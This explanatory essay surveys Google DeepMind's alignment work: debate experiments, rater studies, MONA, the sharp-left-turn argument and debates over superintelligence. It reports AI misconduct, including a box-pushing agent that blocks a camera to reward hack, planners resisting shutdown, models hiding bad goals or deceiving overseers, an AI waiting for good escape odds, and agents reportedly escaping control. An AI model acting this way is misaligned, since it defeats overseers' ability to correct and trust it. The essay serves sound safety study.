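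In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarize the critique without checking it. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is the most harmful error in training because it rewards bad work. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable ones. Still, the apparent need for the judge to check claims fits Google DeepMind's finding that a critic may be able to identify the right verdict but unable to convince the judge of it.

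Rebuttals made no difference in these tests or with Google DeepMind's normal judge. They may matter only when the judge is very weak or when the debaters can learn from them in training.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, covers 507 decisions by people in five experiments. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one experiment, in which each person read a single debate about a scientific or technological development. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This gives some support to the juries Voudouris proposed, at least with human jurors. Going from three to seven AI judges brought no significant gain.

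Results for individual AI judges were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Stronger AI judges had less room to improve than the human judges because they already knew most of the answers. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false belief, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained about ten points, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. The benefit of debate therefore seems to depend heavily on the judge, which complicates a plan that expects AI to do most of the judging.

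Giving people arguments on both sides does not always improve their overall accuracy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer hard questions with the help of a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

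### Google DeepMind's work on human raters and MONA

Google DeepMind's fact-checking study shows the same trade-off in more detail. In its 2025 plan, the team had already warned that people might defer to an AI that "spoon-fed" them a persuasive explanation. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, Jain and colleagues found that individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with search results and quotations. This evidence helped when the AI's own verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the verdict was right but did significant harm when it was wrong. The researchers also tried a one-round debate, showing raters one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This neither made raters too trusting nor improved their accuracy. The AI had no training in arguing both sides, and raters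 had about twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help, so many may have ignored it.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a different approach to errors that an overseer cannot detect. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for later rewards, so a model can learn to set up a hack several steps ahead. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead reward each action only for its immediate result and for how useful the overseer expects it to be, so the model gains nothing from preparing a hack whose purpose the overseer doesn't understand. In one of their tests, an agent is supposed to push a single box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from Google DeepMind's released data that the agent cheated in 91.5%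 of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA. However, the MONA agent was trained with approval from an ideal overseer that already knew how to do the task. When Heath used a learned overseer instead, in much shorter training runs, the agent still did not cheat, but in the best run it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, and it would make a discovery like AlphaGo's Move 37 very unlikely. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with methods such as debate. They do not think today's systems need MONA.

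## Whether the methods would carry over to superintelligence

In Google DeepMind's August 2026 experiment, the judge was only somewhat weaker than the model it supervised. A superintelligence would be much further ahead of its overseers, and many critics expect alignment methods to fail as that gap grows. The best-known argument for this is the "sharp left turn", which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

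### Soares's argument

Soares expects some developer will eventually build an AI that generalizes far beyond its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically in its most dangerous skills. Humans similarly reached the Moon although evolution never selected anyone for rocket engineering. He predicts that the AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment will not.

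His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that spread a person's genes, including hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They went on enjoying food and sex for their own sake, and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares also expects the same of AI, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately and plan well. Those lessons are useful for almost any task, so very different systems develop the same general competence. But a competent planner can pursue nearly any goal, and there is no comparable pressure toward the goal its developers want. Growing competence may also undo earlier safety training. A developer can train a weak model to let people switch it off, but a strong planner can work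 out that it will better achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running.

On this view, early success at alignment is weak evidence that the methods will keep working. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to answer moral questions well. The company decides that alignment was easy, and then the AI's abilities outgrow the training. Soares admits that his view is inconvenient to test, because he expects little further warning before the sharp left turn. He says he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance.

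The evolutionary analogy rests on a single case, and natural selection had no foresight. Soares grants that developers who see the problem coming have a better chance. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review, sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much the AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it, though its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Amplified oversight depends on overseers still being able to judge the AI's work as its abilities grow. If they can, they can correct its goals along the way, which natural selection was far too slow to do with humans.

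### Breaking the argument into claims

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong tried to make the threat more precise. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), they divided it into three claims:

1. An AI's capabilities will generalize to many domains.
2. Alignment methods that worked before will fail during this transition.
3. People will be unable to step in, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't fix the problem fast enough.

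In their view, the danger does not require all the capabilities to generalize at once or in a sudden jump. It could arise even if AI improves gradually, as long as people react too slowly.

Krakovna and her co-authors suggested that capabilities might generalize far once an AI does much of its learning outside the training process, as human culture developed faster than human genes. A model might keep notes for itself, so that its knowledge builds up over time. It might also find a faster way of thinking, and do the equivalent of a week's thought with the computing power it once needed for a day's. Safety methods that work by adjusting the model in training could then miss the most important learning.

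A sudden jump in capability could come from a bottleneck. A model may improve steadily at many skills but lack another that it needs to use them well. That skill might be situational awareness, an understanding of its own place in the world and of how its developers train and use it. Once the model has that, its existing skills could all become more useful at once.

In a second post, the four researchers wrote that the most promising plan they had found for such a transition was to align a model beforehand and rely on it to preserve its own goals. The model must acquire good goals before it acquires situational awareness, because a model that understands its training while it still has bad goals has a reason to hide them. The developer would therefore keep testing the model and start again after any sign of bad goals or premature awareness.

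The model must then be both motivated and able to keep its goals. Motivation is the easier condition to meet, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if one's future self still has it. To be able to keep its goals, the model must be able to predict how a change in its thinking would affect them, and it must develop this ability before it becomes good at planning in general. Similarly, people who aren't especially good at planning may still predict that a trip to Las Vegas could turn them into gamblers. But the plan fails if the model develops this ability only together with general planning ability.

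One commenter objected that a model could preserve its goals perfectly and still go wrong if those goals matched the developers' wishes only in familiar situations. Krakovna agreed that this was a significant challenge, but hoped that a model sufficiently aligned with the goal of helping people would ask them how to apply that goal in unfamiliar situations. The objection describes goal misgeneralization, which Google DeepMind's 2025 plan relies on robust training to address, so better oversight alone would not be enough.

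### Shah's reasons for optimism

Rohin Shah leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, he stressed that his opinions were his own. He considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify working on it, but has seen no argument establishing that it is the default outcome.

A common argument is that flawed feedback will teach AI to deceive its overseers, and Shah agrees that this could easily happen. However, he expects developers to use reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week or a month at most, which would naturally teach an AI to get a high score by the end of the task. An AI trying to take over the world would need much longer-range goals. Shah concedes that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and says he knows of no argument that rules this out. His point would also be weaker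 if developers started training on much longer tasks.

He was also unmoved by most existing examples of AI scheming. In some, he thought the model was playing an incompetent villain from science fiction. In others, it deceived its developers to protect a value they might well endorse, such as refusing to help with harmful requests.

Shah's other main reason for optimism is that many problems should appear early, while developers still have time to work on them. He acknowledges that an AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed at something worse. Alignment methods must therefore generalize from AI that cannot take over to AI that can. In a forum comment, he called this gap much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, and superintelligence.

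This is a good reason to doubt that today's methods must work on a superintelligence at the first attempt, because developers would have tested their methods on systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one. It is less reassuring about an AI that is waiting for a chance to misbehave, because a small gain in power could cause a large change in its behavior.

Shah doesn't base his optimism on how well current models behave. His original worries were about AI that makes arguments people cannot follow or reasons in ways too alien to monitor, and in December 2025 he thought existing systems barely raised these problems. Good results so far are therefore little evidence about future results. Soares would agree, but he and Shah differ on what to expect without such evidence.

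Shah has nonetheless written that the defenses in the 2025 plan could scale to superintelligence, though more so those meant to align a model than those meant to contain it. He said this in passing, without a detailed argument, and added that he expected to run into problems he hadn't foreseen.

### Testing approximate continuity

Early warning depends on the plan's assumption of approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities won't jump sharply as inputs such as computing power increase. Shah and colleagues tie the assumption to those inputs, not to calendar time, so fast progress alone doesn't refute it.

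Fast progress still reduces the benefit of continuity. Suppose a developer needs four months to test each generation of models and repair its faults. That is enough time if generations are a year apart, but if they are three months apart, the next one arrives before the repairs are finished, even though each step in capability is no larger. Google DeepMind proposes letting AI do more of the safety work, which helps only if the developer can trust that AI.

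Google DeepMind's own figures mildly support the assumption. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. A big shift in how engineers write code had not caused a jump in capability. The News International reports that the share of code changes written largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, although people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes.

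Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark in November that self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's gains may not contradict the October report. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people. AI assistance could be keeping progress on its usual path as new ideas become harder to find. Progress elsewhere may be less steady. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assumption allows for such acceleration, but a doubled pace would halve the time available to react. These figures cannot rule out a bottleneck that AI has yet to pass.

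Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised Google DeepMind for publishing its assumptions but called the assumption of continuity "scary as all hell". He pointed to the jumps between OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of the plan's authors replied that these jumps were well within their definition of continuity, and that they intended their approach to handle larger ones. A release may look like a leap to users even if its developers saw gradual progress. The author added that they could be wrong about discontinuous jumps.

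This reply doesn't answer another of Mowshowitz's points, that capabilities can rise smoothly while behavior changes abruptly, because a new strategy suddenly becomes worth trying. For example, an AI's chance of escaping undetected might rise gradually from 1% to 60%, and the AI might make no attempt until the odds were in its favor. Approximate continuity concerns capabilities, so it offers no protection here. Google DeepMind does test for such behavior by giving models realistic opportunities for sabotage. Shah and Farquhar guess that these tests are unlikely to catch very competent schemers but might catch earlier, clumsier ones.

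Mowshowitz wants Google to decide in advance who can halt development after an unexpected jump, and to make strong commitments about it. Shah dislikes firm commitments because the best course of action keeps changing and companies can abandon their promises anyway. He notes that a few years earlier, many researchers wanted to add alignment papers to AI training data. Now they would rather remove them, partly because the papers could help a misaligned model evade its safeguards. Shah prefers audits by outside experts, and has said that his team might call for a slowdown or a pause if it were unprepared. His objection to firm commitments is persuasive for research methods, which do change, but weaker for emergency powers, because there may be no time to negotiate them during the emergency.

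### Whether there is a plan for superintelligence

Several forum commenters told Shah that Google DeepMind has no plan for aligning superintelligence. One pointed out that the 2025 paper leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. Shah replied that, as he recalled, the phrase meant risks other than misalignment. He also rejected the demand for the kind of plan the commenters wanted. His approach is to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat.

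The commenter answered that huge projects such as the Apollo program must have had an early list of their core problems and some plausible solutions. Shah replied that the 2025 paper is a plan by that standard. This is a fair point, since the paper names the problems and proposes methods for each. But the commenter was also asking for reasons to think those methods would still work on a superintelligence, and the paper doesn't try to show that they would.

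Mowshowitz is sure that amplified oversight will fail at some level of capability, and sees the real dispute as how high that level is. He proposed a test that researchers could run now, in which people who have never learned to code use AI help to judge programming work. Google DeepMind's debate experiment similarly used a weaker AI to judge stronger ones, but the gap in ability was much smaller.

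Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate paper, is skeptical that current methods would carry over to superintelligence. He heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, but he spoke in a personal capacity in the interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. According to Patel's summary, he thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

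Google DeepMind is not relying on a single approach. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working, any one of them was enough, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

It is doubtful that the methods would fail independently. If Soares is right, a single change in the AI would defeat many of them together. An AI that could deceive the judge in a debate, for example, might also deceive the people monitoring it. Adding methods helps much less if they share a weakness, though Christiano's estimate doesn't show that a combination of methods will fail.

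Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation in September 2026. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports his view that researchers still understand very little about how to make AI reliably want what humans want, and that capabilities are advancing faster than alignment. He cited reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His former colleague Josh Engels, who had left for METR, said nobody yet knows how to make AI safe enough for recursive self-improvement.

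Shah gave his interview before these incidents, so his doubts about earlier examples of scheming don't settle how to interpret the new ones. Engels himself thought the incidents he cited were not especially dangerous in isolation. Chughtai's main demand was that companies slow down and coordinate. That is compatible with the 2025 plan, which calls for effective governance alongside technical work, but it implies that there may be less time than the plan assumes.

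### Who would do the alignment research

Shah disputes that Google DeepMind's real plan is to have AI solve alignment for it, as critics often say of every AI company. He compares using AI in alignment research to hiring people. More workers can do more research, and some may be better at it than he is, but nobody would describe his safety plan as "hire people". He also says that, as far as he remembers, the paper's chapter on misalignment doesn't discuss automated alignment research. The paper does say that its approach could be specialized to produce an AI that does safety research, though this isn't the approach's main purpose.

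Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast AI 2027, took up the hiring analogy and asked Shah to imagine ten thousand copies of one new employee, each thinking fifty times faster than everyone else. If some of them worked in recruitment and had bad intentions, they could hire more like themselves and eventually push out the founders. He added that current models already cheat on assignments and mislead their managers. Shah replied that human employees do these things too, and are better at not getting caught. He said he would be far more optimistic if these were the only problems with automated alignment research. But he agreed that the evidence so far should not reassure anyone much about scheming, because the models were still not very capable.

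Another commenter argued that there are only two ways to avoid eventually handing the whole job of alignment to AI. Either the best current methods keep working however capable AI becomes, or people keep up well enough to help invent new methods. Shah's comments suggest that he hopes for some of both. Neither is certain, and the second gets harder if AI research accelerates. Christiano says he hopes AI will find the solution during the acceleration.

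AI could also fail at this work without scheming. A capable but careless model might produce alignment theories that are convincing and wrong. Debate should help a judge catch such errors, but it has been tested least on open-ended work like alignment theory.

Shah is right that the 2025 plan consists mostly of research that people have chosen and can direct. For superintelligence, though, DeepMind hopes that each aligned generation of AI will help align the next, so the critics' description fits that later stage much better.

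### The change of emphasis in 2026

In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar announced a change in their team's priorities. The team had mostly worked on conceptual methods that it thought could scale to superintelligence. It had avoided work on aligning current Gemini models, because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Now a newer group, Deep Alignment, works with the Gemini teams to improve the alignment of the models Google releases. One of its projects trains models on artificially generated documents meant to instill good principles.

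Shah and Farquhar gave three reasons. They think the first AI that can greatly accelerate AI research will probably be similar enough to current models that progress on current models will transfer to it. Choices made now, such as having models reason in text that people can read, may also persist in later models. And if near-future Gemini models end up driving AI research themselves, those are the models that need to be aligned.

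The team is still pursuing debate. Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of the effort in amplified oversight was going into debate experiments, and the main results appeared a month later. The change is also consistent with Shah's view that success with current models is little evidence about superintelligence, because he and Farquhar claim only that such success may transfer to AI that accelerates research.

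It concedes that methods designed for superintelligence might arrive too late to help with the models that matter first. It also makes the later stages more dependent on those models. If they are only superficially aligned, they could pass their faults on to their successors when they do research on those successors, much as Kokotajlo's bad recruits would hire more people like themselves.
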